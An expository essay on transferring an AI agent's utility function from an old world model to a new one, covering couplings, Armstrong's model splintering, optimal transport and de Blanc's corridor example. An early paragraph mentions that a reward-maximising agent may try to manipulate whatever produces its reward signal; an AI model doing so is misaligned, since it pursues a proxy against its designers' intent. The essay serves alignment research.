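# Choosing the correspondence that carries an AI's values from an old world model to a new one

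## How values pass from an old world model to a new one, and why the route is not unique

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a model of its surroundings and a goal. The model assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and the goal ranks these possibilities from better to worse. Programmers normally write the goal in the model's terms, because the agent has no other terms to work with. An agent that learns from experience will sooner or later replace its model with a better one. The old goal then refers to things that the new model may not contain, and the agent cannot plan again until it has a version of the goal in the new terms.

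De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this situation an *ontological crisis*, where "ontology" means the agent's model. The paper's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can score any state of the world by looking at its atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer sharply defined or fundamental, and the model may not include them at all. The agent can then make better predictions, but it has no way to score the states it predicts.

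One way to avoid translating the goal between models is to define it over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that pursues the signal may also try to manipulate whatever produces it. De Blanc therefore keeps the goal defined in a model that the programmers understand and looks for a systematic way to translate it into other models.

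### The transfer rule

A *world model* is a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. The old model has worlds w0 with probabilities Q0(w0), and the new model has worlds w1 with probabilities Q1(w1). The agent's utility function U assigns a number to every old world but is not defined on the new ones.

De Blanc proposes to build a function from the new worlds back to the old ones and then to apply U to the result. The function is stochastic, which means that for each new world it returns a probability distribution over old worlds and not just one of them. A new world that resembles two old ones can then take something from both. Its utility becomes an average:

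V(w1) = Σ P(w0 | w1) · U(w0), summed over all old worlds w0.

Here P(w0 | w1) is the weight the function assigns to w0 given w1, and V(w1) is the *transferred value* of w1. De Blanc obtained the weights from an algorithm designed to make each model simulate the other, but the rule works with weights from any source.

De Blanc's states come without fixed probabilities. When both models do have probabilities, it is natural to require that averaging the weights over the new worlds, counting each at its probability Q1, gives back the old probabilities Q0. Otherwise the translation would also change how likely the old worlds were, which is a separate matter from how good they were. Weights that meet this requirement correspond to a *coupling*. Koperberg (2022), in *Couplings and Matchings*, defines a coupling of two finite probability distributions as a joint distribution P(w0, w1) over pairs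 whose totals reproduce both. Adding up all the pairs that contain a particular old world gives Q0 of that world, and likewise for the new worlds and Q1. Dividing P(w0, w1) by Q1(w1) gives the weights. This requires Q1(w1) to be positive, so the rule does not assign a value to a new world that has zero probability in the new model.

In an invented example, an agent's old model has two worlds, one in which a person is "alive" (utility 1, probability 0.5) and one in which the person is "dead" (utility 0, probability 0.5). The agent then adopts a model with three worlds, in which the person is "active" (0.3), "in coma" (0.4) or "frozen but revivable" (0.3). "Alive" may describe the same situation as any of the three. "Dead" may describe the same situation as coma or frozen, since the old model's idea of death was crude, but not active. This list of permitted pairs is the *compatibility relation*,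 and each of its five pairs is a link. Active has value 1 because only "alive" is compatible with it. The values of coma and frozen depend on how much of their probability comes from "alive", and neither model contains that number.

### When two models fit together

Some compatibility relations allow no coupling, so one has to check that a coupling exists before asking which to use. For example, if coma and frozen had a combined probability of only 0.4, the 0.5 probability of "dead" could not all be assigned to them.

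The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worked out the condition in a series of posts on *model splintering*, his term for when a concept or reward that served well in one model has no single natural extension to the next. *Generalised models as a category* introduced the basic object in early 2021. This is a *generalised model*, a set of features together with a probability distribution. A feature has a label and a set of values, such as "room empty?" with the values true and false, or "room temperature?" with the positive numbers. A world is an assignment of values to all the features, in which a feature can take several values or none. For example, a room that does not exist has no temperature. In one of Armstrong's toy cases, pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4, temperature is their product, and each of the sixteen resulting combinations of pressure, volume and temperature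 has probability 1/16. The model represents the gas law by giving every other combination probability zero, not by including an equation.

Two such models fit together, on Armstrong's definition, if a relation r between their worlds satisfies two inequalities:

Q0(A) ≤ Q1(r(A)) for every set A of old worlds,

Q1(B) ≤ Q0(r⁻¹(B)) for every set B of new worlds.

The set r(A) contains every new world linked to some member of A, and r⁻¹(B) contains every old world linked to some member of B. *Generalised models as a category* explains the inequalities as a flow of probability along the links. All of A's probability flows into r(A), so r(A) must have at least as much probability as A. It may have more, because other old worlds may also be linked to its members. If a group of old worlds and a group of new worlds are linked only to each other, no probability can enter or leave, so the two groups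 must have exactly the same probability.

In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (June 2021), Armstrong proved that these conditions suffice. If they hold, a coupling exists. That is, there is a third generalised model with the features of both, whose distribution is positive only on pairs in the relation and has Q0 and Q1 as its totals. Armstrong describes the two original models as "different, consistent, facets" of this underlying one. But the joint distribution "need not be uniquely defined".

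The proof shows where the freedom to choose a route comes from. Every old world with positive probability has at least one link, because otherwise the first inequality would imply that its probability is at most zero. We choose one link for each of these old worlds and move all its probability along that link. The old totals are now right, but the new totals are usually wrong, with some new worlds holding too much and others too little. If a new world holds too much, we can redirect the probability it receives from each old world along any other links that old world has. The new worlds those links reach may also receive probability from further old worlds, which have further links, and so on.

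Suppose that this search never reached a new world with too little. Let A be the old worlds that the search has reached and B the new ones. By construction, B is r(A), everything sent from A lands in B, and everything in B comes from A. So B currently holds exactly Q0(A), which by the first inequality is no more than Q1(B), the amount it should hold. But B contains a world with too much, so it must also contain one with too little, which contradicts the assumption. There is therefore always a path from a world with too much to one with too little. Shifting a small amount ε along this path reduces the total error by 2ε. Since the candidate distributions form a closed and bounded set, one of them has the smallest total error. That error must be zero, because otherwise another shift would reduce it.

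In the running example, we can start by sending all of "alive" to active and all of "dead" to coma. Active then has 0.2 too much, coma has 0.1 too much, and frozen has 0.3 too little. One repair moves 0.2 of "alive" from active to frozen and 0.1 of "dead" from coma to frozen. Another moves 0.2 of "alive" from active to coma, which leaves coma with 0.3 too much, and then moves 0.3 of "dead" from coma to frozen. Both repairs make every total correct, but the first leaves 0.2 of "alive" in frozen and none in coma, while the second leaves 0.2 in coma and none in frozen.

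The existence result is a finite case of a theorem in Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), which was proved long before anyone applied it to AI. Koperberg states the finite version: a coupling that puts all its probability on a relation exists if and only if no set of worlds on one side has more probability than the set of its partners. When both models' probabilities add up to 1, checking one direction is enough because it implies the other. If B is a set of new worlds and A is the set of all old worlds with no link to B, then the partners of A lie outside B, so Q0(A) ≤ 1 − Q1(B). Rearranging gives Armstrong's second inequality for B. Armstrong needs both inequalities because a generalised model's probabilities do not have to add up to 1, and the two together force the totals to agree.

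Koperberg also shows that the finite theorem is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the condition for pairing every member of one group with a different, acceptable member of another. Both belong to the same family as the max-flow min-cut theorem of network theory. The connection to networks is the most useful in practice. The network has a pipe from a source to each old world with capacity Q0, a pipe of unlimited capacity along each link, and a pipe from each new world to a sink with capacity Q1. A coupling is a flow that fills every pipe at the source. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate the source from the sink. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017), Justin Hsu's doctoral thesis, uses this theorem to prove a more general one about approximate couplings. The smallest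 cut never includes an unlimited pipe, so every candidate cut leaves some set A of old worlds attached to the source and cuts the pipes to the sink from all their partners. Its capacity is 1 − Q0(A) + Q1(r(A)), which is at least 1 exactly when A satisfies the inequality Q0(A) ≤ Q1(r(A)). Any standard network-flow program will therefore find either a coupling or a set of worlds that makes one impossible. It will return only one coupling, and a different program, or the same one with the worlds in a different order, may return another.

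The condition has to hold for sets of worlds. In a July 2021 post, Armstrong restated it for single worlds only, which is too weak. Suppose there are three old worlds a, b and c and three new worlds x, y and z, each with probability 1/3. Suppose also that a and b are linked only to x, and c is linked to y and z. Every single world passes the test, because its partners have a total probability of at least 1/3. But no coupling exists, because a and b have a combined probability of 2/3 that can only go to x, and x has a probability of only 1/3.

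### When there is a choice to make

Suppose the links contain a cycle, a closed route that alternates between old and new worlds, and a coupling puts positive probability on every link in it. Koperberg describes how to turn this coupling into another by adding a small amount of probability to every second link in the cycle and subtracting the same amount from the others. Each world in the cycle gains on one link what it loses on the other, so its total probability does not change. In the running example, the cycle goes from "alive" to coma, to "dead", to frozen, and back to "alive".

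The same adjustment can be made in either direction around the cycle. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook by Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi, uses this to show that any coupling with a cycle is the average of two others. Couplings that are not averages of others are called extreme. They therefore contain no cycles, and with n old worlds and m new ones they use at most n + m − 1 links. Every other coupling is a mixture of extreme ones.

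If the relation has no cycles, the probability on each link is uniquely determined. Some world then has only one link, which must carry all of that world's probability. We can remove that world, reduce its partner's probability by the same amount, and repeat until every link has a probability. This covers the simplest model changes, in which each new world falls inside exactly one old world. For example, a model that divides "alive" into "awake" and "asleep", and leaves "dead" as it was, passes the value 1 from "alive" to both new worlds. Armstrong's definition of a refinement in *Generalised models as a category* requires almost exactly this. It includes a function from new worlds to old ones, which may leave some new worlds without a counterpart but never gives a new world two. Merging several old worlds into one also leaves no choice, and the merged world takes the average utility of its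 parts. Difficulty arises when new distinctions cut across the old ones, as "coma" and "frozen" cut across "alive" and "dead".

The amount of freedom is easy to count. A coupling assigns one number to each link, and each world imposes one equation, namely that its links add up to its probability. Within each connected piece of the relation one of those equations follows from the others, because both sides have the same total. The number of free dimensions is therefore

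links − worlds + connected pieces.

For the example, this is 5 − 5 + 1 = 1. When every old world may match every new one, the count becomes (n − 1)(m − 1), which *A note on the diameter of transportation polytopes with prescribed source degrees* (2012) gives as the dimension of the set of all such couplings. With 10 old worlds and 100 new ones, the two models do not determine 891 of the numbers.

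The formula must count only links that can carry probability in at least one coupling. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) proves a closely related result, that the flows through a network have as many dimensions as the network has arcs, minus its nodes, plus one. Its proof must first discard the arcs that no flow from source to sink can use. In the running example, suppose the probability of "alive" changes to 0.3 and that of "dead" to 0.7, with everything else unchanged. Active then absorbs all of "alive", so the links from "alive" to coma and frozen carry no probability in any coupling. Three usable links remain, in two connected pieces, and the count is 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. Coma and frozen must both have value 0. Whether a model change is ambiguous can thus depend on the probabilities as well as on which worlds match.

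*Universal Closest Refinement on Measurable Bipartite Relations* (Chan, 2026) addresses a closely related question but does not settle which coupling to choose. It studies plans that spread the probability of one side's worlds over the links of a relation. Such a plan must use up exactly the probability on its starting side but need not produce the right totals on the other, so the class is wider than the couplings. Chan calls these plans "typically highly nonunique" but identifies a class of them that spread the probability as evenly as the links allow, relative to the capacities at the far end. Chan proves that these plans come closest to the target under a very large family of distance measures at once. The results extend to infinite sets of worlds, which Armstrong's finite theorem does not cover, provided that the relation is closed, so that a sequence of permitted pairs cannot converge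 on a forbidden one. However, the criterion cannot choose between couplings, because it judges a plan by its totals at the far end, and every coupling delivers the right totals and is therefore optimal. The theorem thus leaves the choice open when two models agree about probabilities, though it helps when they disagree.

### How far the values can move

The running example has one free dimension, so a single number s, the probability that "alive" and frozen share, determines the whole correspondence. Active accounts for 0.3 of the probability of "alive", which leaves 0.2 for coma and frozen together, so coma gets 0.2 − s. The rest of coma and frozen comes from "dead", with 0.2 + s in coma and 0.3 − s in frozen. No amount can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 0.2. Dividing each new state's share of "alive" by that state's probability gives the transferred values, which are 1 for active,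 (0.2 − s)/0.4 for coma and s/0.3 for frozen.

| s | Value of active | Value of coma | Value of frozen | Which ranks higher | Average value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | coma | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| about 0.086 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | neither | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | frozen | 0.5 | 0.108 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | frozen | 0.5 | 0.183 |

Either coma or frozen can rank higher, and by a large margin. Suppose the agent has a procedure that moves people into the frozen state, and can apply it whenever the new model classifies them as comatose. The procedure lowers expected value by 0.2 at s = 0 and raises it by about 0.27 at s = 0.2. Agents with these two values of s agree about what will happen to the person, had the same utility function before the change, and used the same transfer rule. Yet one would avoid the procedure and the other would use it, which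 is hard to describe as a small imprecision in the translation.

Active, however, ranks first whatever s is. The ambiguity affects only new worlds whose old counterparts differ in utility, and how much of it matters depends on which choices the agent faces.

### What every coupling has in common

Two things hold for every coupling, in this example and in general. The average value, taken over the model's own probabilities, does not change. To see this, multiply each transferred value by the probability of its world and add up:

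Σ Q1(w1) V(w1) = Σ Σ P(w0, w1) U(w0) = Σ Q0(w0) U(w0).

The left-hand equality is the transfer rule multiplied through by Q1, and the right-hand one holds because the coupling's totals on the old side are Q0. An agent that changes its model in this way therefore does not judge its prospects better or worse merely because it describes them differently. This guarantee covers only the probabilities that the new model starts with. As soon as an action shifts probability from coma to frozen, the result depends on s. In the example, the constraint requires only that 0.4 times the value of coma plus 0.3 times the value of frozen equals 0.2, so raising one value lowers the other.

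The spread of values, meanwhile, never grows. Each transferred value is an average of old utilities, so it cannot lie above the best of them or below the worst. The variance obeys a stricter law:

variance of U = variance of V + average variance of U within a new world.

The last term is zero or positive, so V varies no more than U did. In the running example, the variance of U is 0.25, and the table shows that the variance of V is between 0.107 and 0.183. V keeps all of U's variance only if every new world draws on old worlds that all have the same utility, as active does.

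The loss occurs because the rule treats doubt about the correspondence in the same way as doubt about the facts. If frozen receives the value 1/3, this could mean that being frozen is a third as good as being alive. It could also mean that the agent used to describe one in three of the cases now called frozen as alive, with the full value of life, and that the new model cannot distinguish them from the others. These are different claims about what matters, and a programmer might well want to treat them differently, but the agent has only the number after the transfer.

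### Models that do not quite agree

All of this assumes the easy case, in which the old and new models are perfectly consistent. Armstrong points out that even the standard example doesn't meet this condition. The ideal gas laws only approximate a model of atoms bouncing around, because they leave out, for instance, the mass of the molecules, so no relation between the two models satisfies the inequalities.

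Armstrong's extension has a much weaker requirement, that every world with positive probability be linked to at least one world with positive probability in the other model. A joint distribution on the links still exists, but its totals differ from Q0, Q1, or both. Armstrong measures the smallest possible combined difference and uses a number α between 0 and 1 to set how much of it falls on each model. At α = 0 the old model counts as correct and the new one as an approximation, at α = 1 the reverse holds, and in between both are approximations of something else. An agent that adopts a new model because it is more accurate would presumably set α to 1. The totals for the new model are then exact, and the average value may shift by at most half of the combined difference times the gap between the best and worst utility.

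So when the two models agree imperfectly, we have to choose α as well as the coupling. Armstrong notes that for any fixed α, the joint distribution is again "not necessarily uniquely defined". Making the models fit better would not remove this ambiguity, because it is present even when they fit perfectly.

### Rogers's objection

Armstrong had presented generalised models as a *category*, which in mathematics is a collection of objects with composable arrows, called morphisms, between them. The models are the objects, and the relations that satisfy the inequalities are the morphisms. These relations compose because if A's partners have at least as much probability as A, and their partners in a third model have at least as much as they do, then the partners in the third model have at least as much as A. Armstrong openly used the category mainly as a convenience. When a commenter on *Generalised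 models as a category* offered to work out the category's structure, Armstrong replied that the practical questions of model splintering came first, and that he didn't yet know whether the formalism would help with them.

In 2022 Rogers, a category theorist, concluded that the formalism's definition of a morphism was not settled enough to build on. Part of the complaint concerns the freedom described above. Within a generalised model, a probability distribution connects features to varying degrees, but a relation between two models only specifies whether each pair of worlds is compatible. Some pairs will be formally compatible yet very unlikely to describe the same situation, and the relation cannot represent this difference. Many probabilistic connections therefore extend the same relation, so Rogers was not surprised that Armstrong's theorem does not determine a unique one.

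Rogers suggested dropping the relation and using the joint distribution itself as the morphism, provided that its marginals are the two models' own distributions. Under this definition, a morphism between fully consistent models is a coupling. Rogers offered this as a guide rather than a finished solution, because Armstrong sometimes allows distributions that cover only some of the possible worlds, and for these the marginals may not exist. Rogers also did not think anyone had yet found the right class of morphisms for the updates that matter in practice. For example, ordinary learning from evidence rules out worlds, which violates Armstrong's conditions.

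For finite models with complete distributions, the suggestion seems a clear improvement because it makes the missing information explicit. Under Armstrong's definition, only one morphism between the two models in the running example uses all five links. Under Rogers's, there is a different one for every s between 0 and 0.2, each giving different values for coma and frozen. An agent that has to act needs one of these morphisms, but the two models and the compatibility relation don't determine which.

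## The case for the cheapest correspondence

An agent that has to settle on one coupling can attach a cost to every pair of worlds, high if the two fit each other badly and low if they fit well, and then take the coupling with the lowest total. Leonid Kantorovich arrived at this problem through work on economic planning, and it became the basis of *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving probability (or goods) from one distribution to another at the least cost. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, writes the finite version as

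minimise Σ c(w0, w1) · P(w0, w1) over all couplings P.

Here c(w0, w1) is the cost of putting one unit of probability on the pair. A pair that the compatibility relation forbids has infinite cost. The total cost and the conditions on P are linear, so standard linear-programming software can solve the problem.

### Why less distortion might mean a better translation

Both models describe the same reality, so De Blanc reasons that each should resemble that reality and that they should therefore resemble each other. If a correspondence pairs very different worlds when a closer pairing is available, it implies that the old model was more mistaken than anything in the two models requires. An agent that accepts this correspondence changes its values because of an error that nobody has found.

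The rule also leaves an agent's values unchanged when the new model is identical to the old one, as it should. If matching a world with itself has zero cost and matching it with any other world has a positive cost, the only coupling with zero total cost matches every world with itself. A model has many other couplings with itself, and most of them would alter the agent's values for no reason.

The cheapest coupling also has the advantage of blending few utilities. Peyré proves that there is always a cheapest coupling as sparse as an extreme one, which means at most 109 links between 10 old worlds and 100 new ones. Every new world needs at least one link, so at most nine have more than one, and at least 91 inherit the utility of a single old world. This limits how much variance is lost in the transfer.

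Finally, anyone can check that a coupling is the cheapest without repeating the search. The check assigns a number f(w0) to each old world and g(w1) to each new world, so that f(w0) + g(w1) never exceeds the cost of the pair. The total Σ Q0 f + Σ Q1 g then cannot exceed the cost of any coupling, because each unit of probability that a coupling puts on a pair adds f(w0) + g(w1) to the total and at least as much to the coupling's cost. Kantorovich's duality theorem states that the highest possible total equals the lowest possible cost. If a coupling's cost equals the total for some choice of f and g, that coupling must be the cheapest, and it can put probability only on pairs for which f(w0) + g(w1) equals the cost.

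### When only one coupling is cheapest

More than one coupling can have the lowest cost. In one of Peyré's examples, the points of the interval from 0 to 2 have to move onto the interval from 1 to 3. One plan moves every point by 1. Another leaves the points between 1 and 2 in place and moves the rest by 2. Both plans move points an average distance of 1, so they tie if the cost is distance. If the cost is squared distance, the average cost is 1 for the first plan and 2 for the second.

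*Brenier's theorem* generalises this advantage of squared distance. Suppose that the worlds of both models are points in the same space, that both distributions have finite variance, and that one of them has a density. Then there is exactly one cheapest coupling, and it sends each point of the model with the density to a single point of the other. On a line, it preserves the order of the points. If the new model has the density, every new world takes its utility from exactly one old world, so no blending occurs.

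Finite models have no density, but the cheapest coupling is still normally unique. *The intrinsic dynamics of optimal transport* (2015) shows that, once the two sets of probabilities are fixed, a generic cost has a unique cheapest coupling, which it credits to Levin. *Limit Laws for Empirical Optimal Solutions in Stochastic Linear Programs* (2020) derives generic uniqueness for finite problems from a condition on the costs. *Quantitative Stability in Discrete Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an exact test, under which a coupling is the only cheapest one if every exchange of partners among the pairs it uses would raise the total cost. Generic uniqueness rules out exact ties but not near-ties, in which a tiny change in the cost produces a very different cheapest coupling.

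### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc had proposed a similar method and worked through a small example. It applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol (its action), the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, with one column per current state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Both models use the same motor and sensor symbols, since these belong to the agent's body.

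De Blanc asks three things of the stochastic function φ from new states to old ones:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic (identical apart from labels), φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

Since an isomorphism has an inverse, de Blanc also looks for a function in the other direction. The paper calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ.

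The criterion comes from *bisimulation*, the idea that each of two systems can simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old model's prediction, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely. Adding these divergences over all columns, the program minimises

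Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The printed formula has an extra translation matrix in both sensor terms. The dimensions do not allow it, and de Blanc's own description of these terms leaves it out.)

In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The old model's matrices for moving right and for sensing are

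```
T0 (right)     A0
0 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
1 0 0 0        0 1 1 0
0 1 0 0        0 0 0 1
0 0 1 1
```

The last column of the movement matrix shows that an agent at the right end stays there if it tries to go further. The matrix for moving left is the mirror image. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells, and the new matrices have the same pattern with one more column and, for movement, one more row. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search from random starting points, which found several local optima. The best result of 10 runs gave this φ:

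| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle cell maps almost equally to the two old interior cells, and each of the other new cells maps to one old cell. The utility function then assigns 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still has the goal its programmers intended.

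Even this best match distorts the dynamics considerably. In the new model, moving right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. In the old model, the middle cell is about half cell 2 and half cell 3, so moving right leads to old cell 3 or 4. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ maps old cell 4 to new cell 5 and spreads old cell 3 over new cells 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283) and 1 (0.001). The old model therefore predicts cell 5 with probability 0.50 and the correct cell, 4, with probability only 0.36. The goal still transferred correctly because the sensors identify the right end and the errors fell on cells that all have utility 0. If the goal had been old cell 3, new cell 4 would have value 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

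De Blanc's method matches structure by minimising an objective, but unlike optimal transport, it does not have to reproduce fixed probabilities. Suppose each model treats all its cells as equally likely. The old right end then has probability 0.25, but φ matches it only with new cell 5, which has probability 0.2. A coupling that keeps the cells in order would have to take the missing 0.05 from new cell 4, which would then have value 0.25. De Blanc's version seems more sensible, because the agent has learned that the goal is a smaller part of the corridor. His objective also multiplies φ by φ⁻¹, so it is not linear, and a search can stop at a local optimum. Two agents that start the search from different random values could therefore end up with different goals.

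### Where the cost comes from

In the corridor example, the two models could be compared because they shared symbols. But models don't always share symbols. An old model might describe people as alive or dead while the new one describes configurations of cells, and no common unit measures how far "dead" is from a configuration of cells.

If both models contain some of the same features, such as body temperature, the cost can be the difference between those features' values in the two worlds. If the models share only the agent's sensors, the cost can be the difference between the observations the agent would expect in each world. Two worlds may look the same now but develop differently, which a *bisimulation metric* takes into account. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that two states are bisimilar if their behaviour is indistinguishable,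 meaning that their observable properties match and they have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) describes how later work relaxed this yes-or-no relation into a distance that is zero exactly when two processes are bisimilar.

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) builds such a distance for models in which an agent receives rewards:

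d(s, t) = the maximum over actions a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · K_d(s, t, a) ].

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. K_d is the smallest average distance, measured by d, between the possible next states of s and those of t, over all ways of matching them. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round records differences in reward, the next adds differences one step ahead, and so on until the values converge. To compare two separate models, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) places them side by side in one larger model and measures the distance between their starting states.

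The reward term is a problem for an agent in an ontological crisis because the new model has no rewards yet, and the correspondence is meant to supply them. The agent can replace rewards with sensor readings, as de Blanc does, but the distance then leaves out any difference that never affects the sensors, even if the programmers cared about it.

When the models share nothing at all, distances within each model may still be comparable. *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2021) credits Mémoli with the idea of matching distributions by their pairwise distances. The *Gromov–Wasserstein* problem is to find the coupling P that minimises

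Σ Σ |d0(w0, w0′) − d1(w1, w1′)|ᵖ · P(w0, w1) · P(w0′, w1′),

where d0 and d1 are distances within the old and new models, and p is a positive exponent, often 2. A good coupling matches worlds that are close together in one model with worlds that are close together in the other. No one has to compare an old world with a new one directly. But P now appears twice, so the problem is quadratic and in general not convex, as Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality*, note. A search can again stop at a local optimum, and no general counterpart of Brenier's theorem exists.

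### What the cost decides in the running example

In the running example, raising s, the probability that "alive" shares with frozen, moves probability onto the pairs (alive, frozen) and (dead, coma) and takes it away from (alive, coma) and (dead, frozen). The total cost therefore changes at the rate

Δ = c(alive, frozen) + c(dead, coma) − c(alive, coma) − c(dead, frozen).

The cheapest coupling depends on the costs only through the sign of Δ. It has s = 0 if Δ is positive and s = 0.2 if Δ is negative.

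Suppose we score every world between 0 and 1, with "alive" and active at 1 and "dead" at 0, and let the cost be the difference between scores. The score could measure present brain activity or the prospect of recovery:

| Score | Coma | Frozen | Δ | s | Value of active | Value of coma | Value of frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 0.4 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prospect of recovery | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

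The following prices confirm the first row. Let the price be 0.2 for "alive", 0 for "dead", −0.2 for active, 0.4 for coma and 0 for frozen. The two prices in each permitted pair add up to no more than the pair's cost, and the total price is 0.2, which equals the cost of the coupling with s = 0. The prices of "alive" and frozen add up to 0.2, while the pair costs 1, and the difference of 0.8 is Δ.

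With scores of this kind, Δ is always twice the difference between the scores of coma and frozen, whether the cost is the distance or its square. The result therefore depends only on which of the two scores higher, not on how much higher. Suppose an agent combines brain activity and recovery into a weighted average. With 44% of the weight on recovery, coma scores 0.312 and frozen 0.308, so frozen has value 0. At 45%, the scores are 0.310 and 0.315, and the value of frozen jumps to 0.67. Nobody could justify choosing one of these weights over the other, yet the choice determines whether the agent would freeze a comatose patient.

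No choice of cost can single out a compromise either, because a value of s strictly between 0 and 0.2 is cheapest only if Δ is zero, and then every s is equally cheap. Similarly, Peyré proves that when every pair is permitted and every world has positive probability, the coupling that treats the two models as independent is cheapest only if all couplings cost the same. Entropy regularisation, which penalises concentrated couplings, removes the jumps but introduces a different principle for choosing.

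### Whether the cost already contains the values

Both scores describe facts about the body without reference to utility. But people who disagree about whether a frozen person still counts as alive will disagree about which score to use, for the same reasons. A natural objection is that the cost contains the values it was supposed to help transfer.

This objection is largely right about minimisation itself. For any extreme coupling, we can assign a cost of 0 to each link it uses and 1 to every other link. Its total cost is then zero, and every other coupling has a higher cost, because the links of an extreme coupling contain no cycle and no other coupling can be built from them alone. Every extreme coupling, however strange, is therefore the lowest-cost choice under some cost, so the advice to choose the cheapest excludes none of them until someone restricts the cost. Peyré illustrates this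 dependence on the cost with two clouds of points, where stretching the space in one direction changes which points the lowest-cost plan pairs.

The argument for a restricted cost has some force, however. A programmer who has to use one simple formula for a million worlds cannot adjust each value separately, and can choose the formula before knowing which decisions will depend on it. But even a formula based on predicted observations, which looks especially neutral, requires someone to decide how much weight to give a brain scan reading today relative to a conversation that might take place in ten years. The dispute in the running example is entirely about that weighting.

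### Learning the cost from trusted matches

A better reply is that people don't have to write down the cost function themselves. They may already be confident about some correspondences between the models. With *inverse optimal transport*, an agent can look for a cost function that gives these correspondences the lowest cost, then apply it to the doubtful cases.

Trusted matches never determine a cost completely. As Peyré explains, adding a fixed amount for each old world and another for each new one changes every coupling's total cost by the same amount, so the cheapest coupling stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless because each added amount cancels in Δ, where it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Multiplying all costs by a positive number also leaves the cheapest coupling the same. A cost of zero everywhere makes every coupling equally cheap, so the agent has to rule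 it out in advance.

If people trust the coupling with s = 0 in a finite model, the agent learns only that Δ is not negative, which is true for a vast range of costs. Peyré, Poon and Tron (2026), in *Second-order geometry of optimal transport*, show that a single coupling can reveal far more in smooth continuous models. For costs of the form −xᵀAy, where x and y are points and A is a matrix of weights, it can reveal A up to scale, provided that the coupling bends in enough different ways. In two or more dimensions, A cannot be recovered this way for Gaussian distributions or finite models, even when the cheapest coupling is unique.

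Methods that assume an entropy-regularised coupling can extract more, because such a coupling puts some probability on every permitted pair and the proportions carry information. If γ is the strength of the regularisation, the matches reveal

Δ = −γ · log [ P(alive, frozen) · P(dead, coma) / (P(alive, coma) · P(dead, frozen)) ].

If one group of doctors matched a sample of cases and arrived at s = 0.1, the ratio would be 1.5 and Δ about −0.41γ. If another group arrived at s = 0.05, the ratio would be one third and Δ about +1.1γ, so no single cost would fit both. Bao, Li and Sun (2026) prove in *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* that one cost can explain several observed couplings exactly only if each is a rescaling of the rows and columns of the others. Noise usually breaks this condition, so they minimise the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between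 the observed couplings and those that the cost predicts. On synthetic data, city travel and online shopping recommendations, this recovered costs more accurately than learning from one coupling. For an agent's values, though, the doctors may disagree for moral reasons rather than because of noise, and the method would still average their answers.

A learned table of costs has no entries for worlds that were not in the sample. To cover those worlds, the agent has to learn weights for features, such as brain activity and prospect of recovery, and compute the cost from them. *Learning Cost Functions for Optimal Transport* (2020) notes that such a cost can predict matches for populations with different proportions. *Sinkhorn Linearization and the Spectral Proxy* (2026) states that the weights are identifiable if and only if every change in them alters the cost by something other than the harmless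 additive amounts.

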